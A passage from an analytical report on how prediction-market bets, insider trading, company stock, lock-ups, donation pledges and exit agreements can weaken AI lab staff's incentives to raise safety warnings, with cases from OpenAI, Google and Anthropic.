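Some of the engineer's colleagues may bet on success, and their efforts might cancel out the engineer's. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company market on whether a project will meet its deadline. The traders are employees with different opinions and private information. Each can also raise or lower the odds of success, at a cost that rises more and more steeply the larger the change.

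In the model, employees who hold more "yes" than "no" contracts always work to finish the project, and those who hold more "no" contracts always work to delay it. Some of this effort is wasted because the two sides undo each other's work, but their efforts rarely cancel exactly. With two equally cautious traders, they cancel only if the price is $0.50. Above that price the net push is towards failure, and below it the net push is towards success.

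The pessimist puts in more effort than the optimist because the same proportional change in the odds moves a probability more when it is closer to one half. Suppose the optimist thinks the project has a 95% chance of success and the pessimist thinks 80%, which gives a price of about $0.90 in the model. If the optimist's work multiplies the odds of success by 1.1, the optimist's estimate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. If the pessimist's work divides the odds by 1.1, the pessimist's estimate falls by 1.6 points, so the pessimist gains more from the same effort.

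A market can therefore do net harm to a project that most people expect to succeed, although in the model the harm is never large enough to turn a likely success into a likely failure. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that helping and hindering a project are equally difficult. In most workplaces it is probably easier to delay a project than to ensure it finishes on time, which would make the problem worse.

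Insiders may also cooperate without speaking to each other. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, study a game between two insiders, Alice and Bob. Each receives a private signal, 0 or 1. The price starts at 0.5, and Alice trades first, which moves it. Bob then either trades or, with a known probability, stays out. Finally, both vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes.

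*Trading On A Rigged Game*, a later and fuller version by Chakraborty and Das, applies this to a product launch. A person's signal could be whether they believe they can finish their share of the work on time, and their vote could be whether they do it. Bob votes according to his signal if he has not traded, but anyone who has traded votes whichever way pays them most.

Suppose the market uses the quadratic rule and Alice raises the price to some p above 0.5. She will vote 1, because a higher outcome increases her profit. If Bob trades, he has two sensible options. He can also vote 1, which makes the outcome 1, and move the price there for a profit of (1 − p)². Or he can vote 0, which makes the outcome 0.5, and move the price back for a profit of (p − 0.5)². Voting 1 earns him at least as much if p is no higher than 0.75. If Alice expects him to trade, she sets the price at 0.75 and gets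 75% of their combined profit. With the other two scoring rules that Chakraborty and Das examine, her share is 68% or 78%.

Bob's private signal has no effect on his vote in this case. Alice chooses the direction in which he would probably have voted anyway, in case he doesn't trade. If he is very unlikely to trade, she instead sets the price at her honest estimate of the outcome. But a small chance that he will trade is enough for them to collude. For example, if Alice thinks there is a 25% chance that Bob's signal is 0, they collude under the quadratic rule whenever his chance of trading is above about 5%.

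If Bob does trade, the final price is exactly right, because he knows how both of them will vote. A company that later checked the market's record would find a perfect forecast and no sign of trouble, which makes evidence on accuracy hard to interpret. In *Corporate prediction markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets reduced mean-squared forecast error by as much as 25% compared with experts. This is good evidence that such markets are useful, but it cannot show that employees did not influence the outcomes. Google's markets were also too optimistic. Sabotage could cause this, but employees' hopefulness about their own company seems a more likely explanation.

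In the model, Alice and Bob each control half of the outcome, and Chakraborty and Das expect the incentive to be weak where each person has little influence. The model is therefore a poor fit for a launch that depends on hundreds of people, and a much better fit for a safety test that one or two people run and sign off.

### When the forecast itself matters

A forecaster can sometimes change an outcome just by publishing a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues, who are mainly interested in AI systems that make predictions, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it matches the probability that results from publishing it. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest by this definition.

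Strictly proper scoring rules do not reliably lead to honest forecasts when the forecaster can influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any such rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast is honest but a different one earns a higher expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. If the event has only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, the designer can choose a rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they want. With more than two outcomes, no rule can guarantee this.

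*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses a simpler model in which the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If the true probability starts at 70% and moves a fifth of the way, the forecast with the highest expected score under the quadratic rule is about 77%, and the true probability ends up at about 71%. Chan proposes paying forecasters a flat fee and penalizing inaccurate forecasts through audits. The auditor must then recognize an inaccurate forecast, which is difficult for rare events.

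Forecasters may also care about a decision that depends on their forecasts. If a company uses its engineers' safety forecasts to decide whether to release a model, an engineer whose stock would be worth more after a release has a reason to understate the danger. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment scheme with a finite budget can fully prevent this kind of distortion if the decision responds to the forecasts at all. The worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the ratio of the forecasters' outside stakes to the budget for paying them. A $1,000 prize for accuracy would do little to deter an engineer with $100,000 of stock value at stake.

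### Reluctance to bet against a desired outcome

Many people are unwilling to bet against their own side even when it pays, although the models so far have assumed that they will. In *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2018) examined whether people would bet against victories for their preferred U.S. presidential candidates and for teams they supported in professional baseball, professional football, college basketball and college hockey. Such a bet is an emotional hedge, because the supporter gets either the win or some money. According to The Journalist's Resource, the researchers designed six tests of whether people want such hedges.

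Participants were very reluctant to bet against their own side, and this cost them money. Neither optimism about winning nor a general dislike of hedging explained the reluctance. Morewedge and colleagues attribute it to identity signaling, meaning that people refused the bet to avoid seeing themselves in an unwelcome way, for example as less loyal supporters.

It is unclear whether this reluctance would survive large stakes. Morewedge and colleagues found that it appeared when the damage to a person's self-image outweighed the money they could gain, which suggests that enough money would overcome it. Suppose that betting against the project would hurt the engineer's self-image as much as losing $2,000, whatever the size of the bet. The engineer would then refuse a bet of 1,000 contracts with an average profit of $500 but accept one of 10,000 contracts with an average profit of $5,000. The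 reluctance would persist at higher stakes if the damage grew with the bet, which it may well do, since staking a month's pay against a cause probably feels worse than staking the price of lunch. A fan's refusal of a small bet is consistent with either fixed or growing damage.

Strong attachment does not always prevent these bets. Agha and Tyler (2016), in *An Investigation of Highly Identified Fans Who Bet Against their Favorite Teams*, describe devoted fans who bet against their own side. For some, the money makes up for a disappointment they already expect. *Disloyalty aversion* (2017) offers some evidence, as its full title states, that people are more reluctant to bet against close others than against themselves. An engineer might then refuse to bet against a teammate's work but be willing to bet against their own, which they can influence most easily.

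Even if most safety staff would refuse to bet against their company's promises, those who did bet would tend to be the ones who cared least whether the promises were kept. An engineer who thinks a required test is pointless can bet that the company will skip it without feeling disloyal. The average reluctance among staff to bet therefore overstates how much protection that reluctance gives. The experiments also measure willingness to hedge rather than to sabotage, because they concern elections and games that a single supporter can hardly affect.

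### Why sabotage for profit is rare

Stock traders have long had a similar opportunity, since they can bet against a company's shares and then burn down its factory or poison its products. Hanson argues in *Market Sabotage is Rare* that this almost never happens. In 2002 a systems administrator at the brokerage PaineWebber bought options that would pay if the firm's stock fell, then set off destructive code on its computers. He lost money on the options and was caught. In 2010 someone shorted a European company's stock and then poisoned its chief executive. The executive survived, and the poisoner was caught. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks looked for people who had traded on advance knowledge of them and found none.

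Hanson concludes that sabotage succeeds only when people can trade with their own money, cause the harm themselves and feel fairly safe from detection. Insurance fraud sometimes meets these conditions, as when people have insured buildings and then burned them. A larger scheme usually needs one person with money and another with access, who struggle to find each other without attracting attention.

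Prediction markets usually involve far less money than stock markets, so Hanson expects even less sabotage there when people have similar power over the outcome. The example of the engineer with 1,000 "no" contracts supports him. If there is a 1% chance that the employer discovers the scheme and the engineer loses $200,000 in future pay, the expected loss is $2,000, more than twice the $900 profit. If the price stayed at ten cents, the bet would become worthwhile above about 2,200 contracts, and 10,000 contracts would bring a profit of $9,000. But in a small market, few people would sell that many contracts at ten cents, so the price would rise. Macey and Enriques (2026) write that traders still hedge with ordinary options and futures instead of prediction markets because prediction markets lack liquidity, meaning they have too few willing buyers and sellers.

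Hanson allows for an exception where an event is much easier to influence than a company's stock price. One example is the case of the basketball player Jontay Porter, discussed in the forum post *What are prediction markets?* Porter earned hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and still manipulated outcomes he controlled so that bets would pay. A betting site noticed an extremely high betting volume and warned the league. The post suggests that Porter would have escaped detection if he had involved fewer associates. This is speculation, but one engineer with a modest account would create less unusual volume than a group.

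Most of the known cases also involve people who failed, so it is hard to estimate how often others succeed. Poison and destructive code leave evidence of a crime, but an engineer who delays a release by asking for another week of review, or speeds one up by not repeating a suspicious test, is doing what colleagues often do for ordinary reasons. The engineer also meets all of Hanson's conditions, with enough money for a small bet, direct control over the work and little fear of detection.

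Hanson mainly recommends ensuring that investigators can subpoena trading records when they suspect a crime. This would deter an engineer who trades under their own name more than one who uses a friend's account. The records would prove only that the engineer made the bet. The employer would still have to show that the extra week of review was unnecessary, or that a careful person would have repeated the test.

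## AI company staff on prediction markets

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using company secrets on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff earlier in the year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the Wired report. Simo's message mentioned Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, but OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported that OpenAI had recently rewritten its policy to explicitly ban staff from using confidential information on such platforms, and that it fired the employee after that change.

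### The flagged trades

Wired also described an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data platform. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, a ledger that shows which digital wallet made each bet but not who owns the wallet. Unusual Whales looked at factors including each account's age, trading history and bet sizes. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Many were bets on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

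In the most striking cluster, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, averaging about $24,000 each. Earlier, two days after OpenAI's board removed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, a new wallet bet that he would return. It made over $16,000 and never placed another bet.

These patterns are suggestive, but they cannot identify anyone. One person may own several wallets, and people outside a company, such as business partners and employees' friends, often know about a launch in advance. A search for new wallets with large bets will also pick up some lucky strangers. If 100 strangers each opened a wallet and bet heavily on a launch date at even odds, about 50 would win, and their accounts would look much like insiders' accounts. Judging the 77 positions therefore requires knowing how many similar bets lost.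 Luck probably doesn't explain why people used 13 new wallets to bet on the same side within two days, but a rumor could.

Journalists have also found smaller clusters of bets. In December 2025, several accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

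### The Google engineer

The largest known case concerns Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer whom US prosecutors charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering on May 27, 2026. They allege that he used internal tools to see the likely results of Google's 2025 "Year in Search" rankings and then traded more than 20 contracts on them under the name "AlphaRaccoon". He allegedly made about $1.2 million, according to *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, brought a parallel civil case.

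Google placed Spagnuolo on leave. On September 2 his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, without outright denying that he had profited from internal information. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they argue that the bets were not swaps, the legal category the CFTC bases its authority on. They also argue that US law does not reach a foreigner in Zurich who bets on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

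The first argument gained some support in November, when a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on another platform are not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). But that dispute was about New York's gambling laws, and one district judge's ruling does not bind another. The wire fraud charge also does not depend on the definition of a swap. As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have ruled on Spagnuolo's motion.

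### Knowing a date and changing it

There is no public evidence that anyone at an AI company has moved a release date, or changed any other event, to win a bet. OpenAI accused its former employee of using confidential information. The flagged trades are consistent with traders knowing a date in advance, and Spagnuolo allegedly read rankings that depended on what millions of other people had searched for.

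Some traders outside AI were better placed to influence the outcomes they bet on. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, fined and suspended an editor of videos by the YouTube star MrBeast who had traded about $4,000 on related contracts with "near-perfect" success. An editor can affect what a finished video contains, but according to Fortune (2026), Kalshi accused him of probably having inside information. Kalshi also suspended Mark Moran, a candidate for the US Senate, for trading on his own campaign.

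The lack of known cases among AI staff is only weak evidence that none exist, because a delay made for profit can look like ordinary caution. Kalshi says its software can flag people who win more often than they should. That would catch both people who successfully manipulated an outcome and people who merely had inside information, without distinguishing between them.

A bet based only on knowledge can affect the bettor's later conduct, even if they placed it with no intention of changing anything. Suppose one of the 13 browser wallets belonged to an engineer who ran the browser's safety tests, and a test failed the night before the launch. Reporting the failure would have put at least $24,000 at risk. In the effort model with c = $400,000, an extra $24,000 for breaking a promise to delay lowers the chance of keeping the promise by about 0.06. If the engineer owned all 13 wallets, at least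 $309,486 would have depended on the launch, which is more than the $200,000 bonus in the earlier example. In the model, effort to keep the promise would then fall to zero.

### Which outcomes staff could decide, and for how much

Markets on release dates are the clearest example of ones an ordinary employee could influence, because one unfinished review can hold up a launch. Markets on which company will have the best model by a certain day raise a similar problem, since a lab can improve its chances by releasing a model just before the deadline. Both large platforms offer bets on whether Altman will leave OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* (2026), but only Altman and a few board members could directly decide that. By contrast, many employees could cause a safety incident or fail to prevent one.

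Markets about companies are small, which limits what any of them could gain. Trading on Kalshi and Polymarket reached $172.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mullan (2026), *Apple Bans Staff Using Secrets On Prediction Markets*, but Kalshi told Bloomberg Law in May that company and financial markets made up about $800 million, or 1%, of its total volume.

Individual AI markets can still be large. Blockchain News' *Trump eases Anthropic security fears as Polymarket odds slip to 94.7%* reported about $16 million in volume for one Polymarket contract about which company would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026. Volume overstates what a trader could win, because it counts a contract again each time someone resells it. Winnings also depend on the price. With Anthropic at 94.7 cents, a correct $1,000 bet on it would have earned about $56. A $1,000 bet on Google, at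 3.65 cents, would have paid out about $27,000 if Google had won and enough people had been willing to sell at that price.

### Platform rules and regulators

Polymarket rewrote its rules in March 2026 (Kirui, 2026, *Polymarket Curbs Insider Bets*). The new rules ban trading on stolen secrets or illegal tips, and they bar anyone who can influence an event from betting on it. Only the last ban is aimed at outcome manipulation. According to *Polymarket Bans Insider Trading*, it applies to people with enough authority to affect the event, so its reach is uncertain. A chief executive plainly has that authority over a release, but an engineer who can delay one by asking for another week of testing may not.

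Enforcement is harder on Polymarket's main platform, where traders use pseudonymous wallets. Polymarket can ban a wallet or refer a case to the authorities, and by August it had sent the names of dozens of its traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*).

Kalshi verifies its customers' identities and can exclude groups of people from a market. Its contract on Tesla's quarterly production, for example, is closed to anyone with material non-public information. Over the summer, Kalshi announced that it would also require users to name their employers before betting on sensitive subjects and would block trades based on their answers, according to Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*. This should stop AI engineers who answer truthfully, though they could still bet through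 a friend's account.

Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). But a Kalshi representative told Bloomberg Law that corporate insider trading was "exceedingly rare if it happens at all". Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo nine days after that interview was published, although his alleged trades were on Polymarket.

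US regulators have so far focused on trading on inside information. In March the CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, called it a "myth" that insider trading rules do not apply to prediction markets. In April the CFTC and federal prosecutors brought cases against Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier who allegedly made more than $400,000 from bets on the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, which he had helped to plan. He has pleaded not guilty. Jay Clayton, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, has said that manipulation is also "plainly criminal".

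Courts may soon say more about people who bet on their own conduct. Moran is suing Kalshi for $15 million over his suspension, and on November 30 Kalshi asked a federal court in Virginia to dismiss the case (Curcio, 2026, *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets*).

### Employers' rules

Apple added a rule on prediction markets to the insider trading policy it filed on November 3, 2026. Staff may not bet using confidential information from their work, whether about Apple or another company, such as a supplier. The rule also covers contractors, consultants and relatives who live with an employee. Mullan cites a report that people who break it may lose their jobs and have to repay stock awards.

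Banks and hedge funds have gone further, with rules that bar employees from betting on whole subjects, or from betting at all, regardless of what they know (Cohen, 2026, *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms*). Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* compares policies at several other companies.

| Employer | What the rule forbids | Does it cover a bet on the employer made without inside information? |
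|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bets that use confidential company information | No |
| Apple | Bets that use confidential information about any company | No |
| Seagate | Speculation about Seagate | Yes |
| Smith & Wesson | Any position connected to the company | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs | Bets on specific companies, elections, financial markets, economic data and geopolitics | Yes |
| Point72 and Balyasny | All prediction-market trades from personal accounts | Yes |

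The last column matters most for safety commitments. An engineer with no inside information could bet at the public odds that a model will ship by June. If the engineer is asked in May to judge a borderline test, the bet is a reason to pass it. A ban on trading on confidential information would allow that bet, but a ban on betting on certain subjects would not. An AI lab would have to include rivals' releases among those subjects, because its own decisions can affect when competitors ship.

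Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a rule that names prediction markets, though ordinary confidentiality duties probably cover some of the same conduct. Google had no comment when Semafor asked in March. Anthropic has considered requiring all employees to sell their stock through preset trading plans once it goes public, but Intelligize notes that such plans would not affect an employee who bets on when a model will be released.

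Davis Wright Tremaine recommends that staff in sensitive roles, including research and development, disclose their prediction-market accounts. It also suggests that employees step aside from work that overlaps with a contract the public can trade. In a lab, this could mean excluding anyone who has bet on a release from the decision about it. Employers can now monitor some of their employees' bets themselves through a partnership that Kalshi announced in August with the compliance company Comply.

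### Markets on safety incidents

Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind asked in 2026 for prediction markets on safety incidents at AI labs, ideally set up by someone outside the labs. A contract might pay if thieves steal a named lab's model before the end of the year, or if a model escapes the lab's controls. Outsiders could use the price as a running estimate of each lab's risk and compare it with the lab's own assurances. A sudden rise might lead a regulator to investigate before an accident. An outside operator would be more willing than a lab to write awkward questions, and would have less reason to decide that an embarrassing event did not count.

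The labs' own staff know the most about these risks. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised his platform because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Polymarket's current rules and OpenAI's policy now forbid much of this insider trading. If staff obeyed them, an incident market would mostly reflect the opinions of outsiders who rely on public test results and past accidents. Such a market could still be useful, but it would miss near-accidents known only to a few staff.

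Letting staff trade would give them a financial stake in safety incidents. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a lab publicly confirms a serious incident by December 31, and it trades at $0.10. An employee who spends $1,000 on "yes" contracts makes $9,000 if the lab confirms one. Spending $1,000 on "no" contracts makes only $111 if it doesn't. An employee can therefore make much more by exposing an incident than by hiding one until January. If the lab has concealed a real incident, the potential profit works like a reward for whistleblowing. But an employee could also make the $9,000 by leaving a known security hole open until it leads to an incident that the lab confirms.

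Settling the contract on an outside investigator's findings would make it harder to profit from concealment, provided the lab let the investigator in, but traders could still profit by causing an incident. The operator could limit each person to 100 contracts, which would cap their profit at $90 at that price. Hardly anyone would cause a serious accident for so little, but few employees would risk their jobs to share what they know for it either.

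## Company stock held by staff who judge safety

Most safety staff own stock in the company they work for. At the leading AI labs, stock makes up a large part of the pay of the people who test models as well as the people who build them. Few safety staff are likely to bet on a release date, and for most of them the stock is probably worth far more than any bet they could place on a prediction market.

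### From grant to sale

A company usually gives a new employee stock options or a promise of shares later. The employee earns these gradually, often over four years, on a timetable called a vesting schedule. Someone who leaves after two years would typically keep half and lose the rest. Companies often make further grants along the way, so a valued employee usually has some unvested stock to lose.

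Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market and the company can usually block a transfer. Labs therefore arrange occasional sales to investors, known as tender offers, and decide when to hold them and who may take part. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, existing holders can sell to the public, but normally only after a waiting period called a lock-up.

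Unvested stock gives an employee a reason to avoid being fired, whatever happens to the share price. Suppose a safety evaluator has $5 million of unvested stock and thinks an unwelcome warning would raise the chance of dismissal by two percentage points. Giving the warning would cost the evaluator $100,000 on average, even if investors never heard about it.

How much staff would lose in a disaster also depends on the type of stock they hold. According to company filings reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91 each. At a share price of $83, such an option is worth about $80 if used, and its value rises and falls almost exactly as a share's does. An option to buy at $83 would bring in $17 if the price rose to $100 and nothing if it fell to $80 or to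 $8, so its holder would have much less to lose from a disaster.

### What a warning costs

Suppose the evaluator has $5 million of vested stock and expects a delayed release to lower the share price by 10%. A warning that causes the delay will cost the evaluator $500,000. In the effort model, with a $200,000 bonus for keeping the commitment and c = $400,000, the evaluator makes an effort only if keeping the commitment is personally worth more than $300,000 to them, and makes full effort only if it is worth at least $700,000.

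A fall of 10% would be a strong but not absurd reaction. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). When that news came out, prediction markets lowered their valuation of the company by only about 4%, though traders already knew it had been through a difficult period, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At 4%, the warning would cost $200,000. A long delay could cost much more if investors thought a rival would use the time to pull ahead. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

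The evaluator loses the $500,000 only if managers act on the warning. If they are sure to release the model anyway, the warning barely affects the stock, and the evaluator risks only the managers' goodwill. Owning stock therefore discourages evaluators most from giving the warnings that managers are likely to act on.

As with the engineer's stock, the incentive reverses if an accident is likely enough and would hurt the company enough. Let d be the fall in the share price from a delay, L the fall from an accident and q the chance of an accident if the company releases the model. If a delay removes the danger, a warning costs the evaluator a fraction d of their stock, and silence costs qL on average. The stock favors a warning when

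q > d/L.

The engineer's stock became worthless after an accident, so L was 1, but most accidents would do less damage. The evaluator may also have sold a fraction s of their stock before an accident happens or before anyone traces it to the model, in which case silence costs them only q(1 − s)L. The table shows how likely an accident must be for the evaluator to lose less by warning than by staying silent, if a delay would lower the stock price by 10%.

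| Fall in share price after an accident | No stock sold by then | 45% of stock sold by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 61% |
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 23% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

An evaluator might hold $5 million of company stock and see a 20% chance of an accident that would cut the share price by 80%. If staying silent would cost the evaluator $800,000 on average and a warning would cost $500,000, the stock encourages a warning. But if the evaluator expects to sell 45% of the stock before the accident, the average cost of silence falls to $440,000, and the stock discourages a warning. Even the 20% risk in this example is far more than most people would accept from a new product, so the stock helps only when the danger is already extreme.

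### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. By November 23 it had fallen to $87.64, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reports that staff holdings were worth an estimated $232 billion at $83 a share, or about $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. Early hires pull that average up. Cameron cites an estimate that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each, while Fore cites a count of at least 400. The estimate Cameron cites also puts up to 2,800 employees above $10 million. If that is right, up to about half the staff have more than twice as much at stake as the evaluator with $5 million. An employee with $44 million would lose $4.4 million if the share price fell 10%.

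MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports, citing the IPO prospectus, that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results.

| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors other than founders |
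| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

The first release was worth about $26 billion at the listing price. Later releases include shares owned by business partners. Canelakes reports that the lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the founders, and that shares may be released earlier after certain quarterly results.

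A lock-up can strengthen or weaken a safety commitment, depending on when it ends. An evaluator who cannot sell for six months has a reason to care about accidents during that time, and little reason to fear a fall in the price that will be over before they can sell. But if the lock-up on 35% of their stock ends next week, even a brief fall may cost them money, while an accident next year would come after they had sold. A staff member who wants to sell soon after the 2026 results would lose most from a warning in the weeks just before then, and Anthropic's timetable gives thousands of colleagues the same reason to hope for good news. Preset trading plans could weaken this incentive by fixing sales in advance.

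Some of the people above the evaluators have no such stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by "financially disinterested trustees", which can elect a majority of the company's board. But the founders and employees have the most money in the company, and Mowshowitz notes that together they can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders vote on this through a special class of stock, which has no cash value of its own and carries votes on only a few matters.

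### OpenAI's stock

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so less is public about what its staff own. For years it paid them in "profit participation units", which gave them a claim on the company's future profits. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Reuters reported that current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of their holdings in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

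OpenAI filed confidential papers for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead. Its valuation had reached $852 billion by then (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). Until then, staff need the company's permission to sell their shares. They may also have a particular reason to avoid bad news before the listing, because the first public price will affect the value of their holdings.

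### Pledges to give stock away

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their stock. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At $83 a share, the pledged stock is worth $112 billion. Each founder would still keep about $4 billion in stock, and a 10% fall in the price would reduce that by about $400 million.

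The promise isn't legally binding, and the company describes it in its filing as voluntary and revocable. It also has little effect on the founders' power. As a group, they control 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to shareholders generally, and a founder who gives away 98% of their shares can keep a say in how the group votes.

About half of Anthropic's staff also take part in a donation program, and by one estimate they have pledged about $23 billion of stock. Anthropic matches each share given by longer-serving employees with three more, and each share given by newer employees with one. The match is in company stock (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), so its value rises and falls with the share price.

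The match can make a warning more costly to a generous employee. Suppose the evaluator with $5 million pledges half of it and qualifies for the three-to-one match. A 10% fall in the price now costs the evaluator $250,000 personally, and it costs the charities $1 million. If the evaluator values a dollar for charity at v dollars of their own, the total loss is worth

$250,000 + $1,000,000v.

This is more than the original $500,000 whenever v is above 0.25. The threshold is 0.5 with a one-to-one match and 1 with no match. A person who pledges half their fortune to charity probably values a donated dollar at more than 25 cents, so the program may well increase the pressure on the longest-serving staff. It also makes giving in to that pressure easier to justify. An evaluator who would be ashamed to pass a doubtful test to pay for a house might feel differently if the money was going to fight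 malaria.

An employee who donates shares to charity keeps a stake in them until the charity sells them, and the charity can't sell them until the employee is allowed to hand them over. According to Pollard, many staff cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its stock into its own charitable fund. Canelakes writes that the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline, reportedly the listing price. The first addition would come near $124.50 a share and be worth roughly $42 billion. If the share price were $120, an employee who cared about the fund might see a delayed release as a threat to tens of billions of dollars for charity.

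### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had used staff's vested stock to discourage them from criticizing it after they left. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever disparaging it and from saying that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose stock they had already earned. Company documents that Piper later published set out this power and also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from tender offers, which could make their stock worthless in practice even if they kept it.

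Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at the company, refused to sign. He said the stock he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Such an agreement is a much stronger incentive than a fall in the share price. An evaluator with $5 million of vested stock would lose $500,000 by causing a delay that lowered the price by 10%, but could lose all $5 million by leaving and saying publicly why. The agreement could also affect people who never left. Managers are more likely to listen to an internal warning if they know that the person who gave it can resign and repeat it in public, and the agreement made doing so very expensive.

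OpenAI gave up the policy within days of Piper's first report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested stock and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision, although his signature was on some of the documents Piper published. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested stock. It also dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from the ones they had signed, except where the promise was mutual. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let former staff take part in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

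OpenAI's power over vested stock could have kept former employees quiet even if, as Altman said, the company never used it. People who signed had no reason to test it, and their silence would have looked the same whether they had nothing to say or feared losing their savings. A public listing would weaken that power, since OpenAI couldn't easily stop former employees from selling shares on an exchange once the lock-up had ended. The company would still control the unvested stock of current employees.

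### Cash instead of stock

The forum post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) proposes that AI companies pay cash instead of stock to the staff who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. It points out that nearly all AI company staff, including these, get much of their pay in stock, which would probably lose value if their employer stopped building and releasing models. Nearly everyone whose job is to warn that a model is unsafe therefore stands to lose a great deal of money by doing so.

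The argument for paying evaluators in cash is strongest for ordinary delays, where evaluators who hold stock clearly gain by staying silent. It is weaker for accidents that could ruin the company, because stock gives evaluators a reason to prevent them that cash does not. But the table shows how high the chance of such an accident must be before stock helps. A good evaluator should object long before the danger reaches 10%, and being paid in cash at least doesn't penalize them for it.

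Paying evaluators in cash instead of stock would cost little compared with what a large lab can raise. One commenter on the post estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in stock. Replacing that stock with cash for a thousand employees would take roughly an extra $600 million a year. The proposal covers only evaluators, and 50 of them would need about $30 million extra a year at the same rates. Anthropic, by comparison, raised $81.3 billion in its listing.

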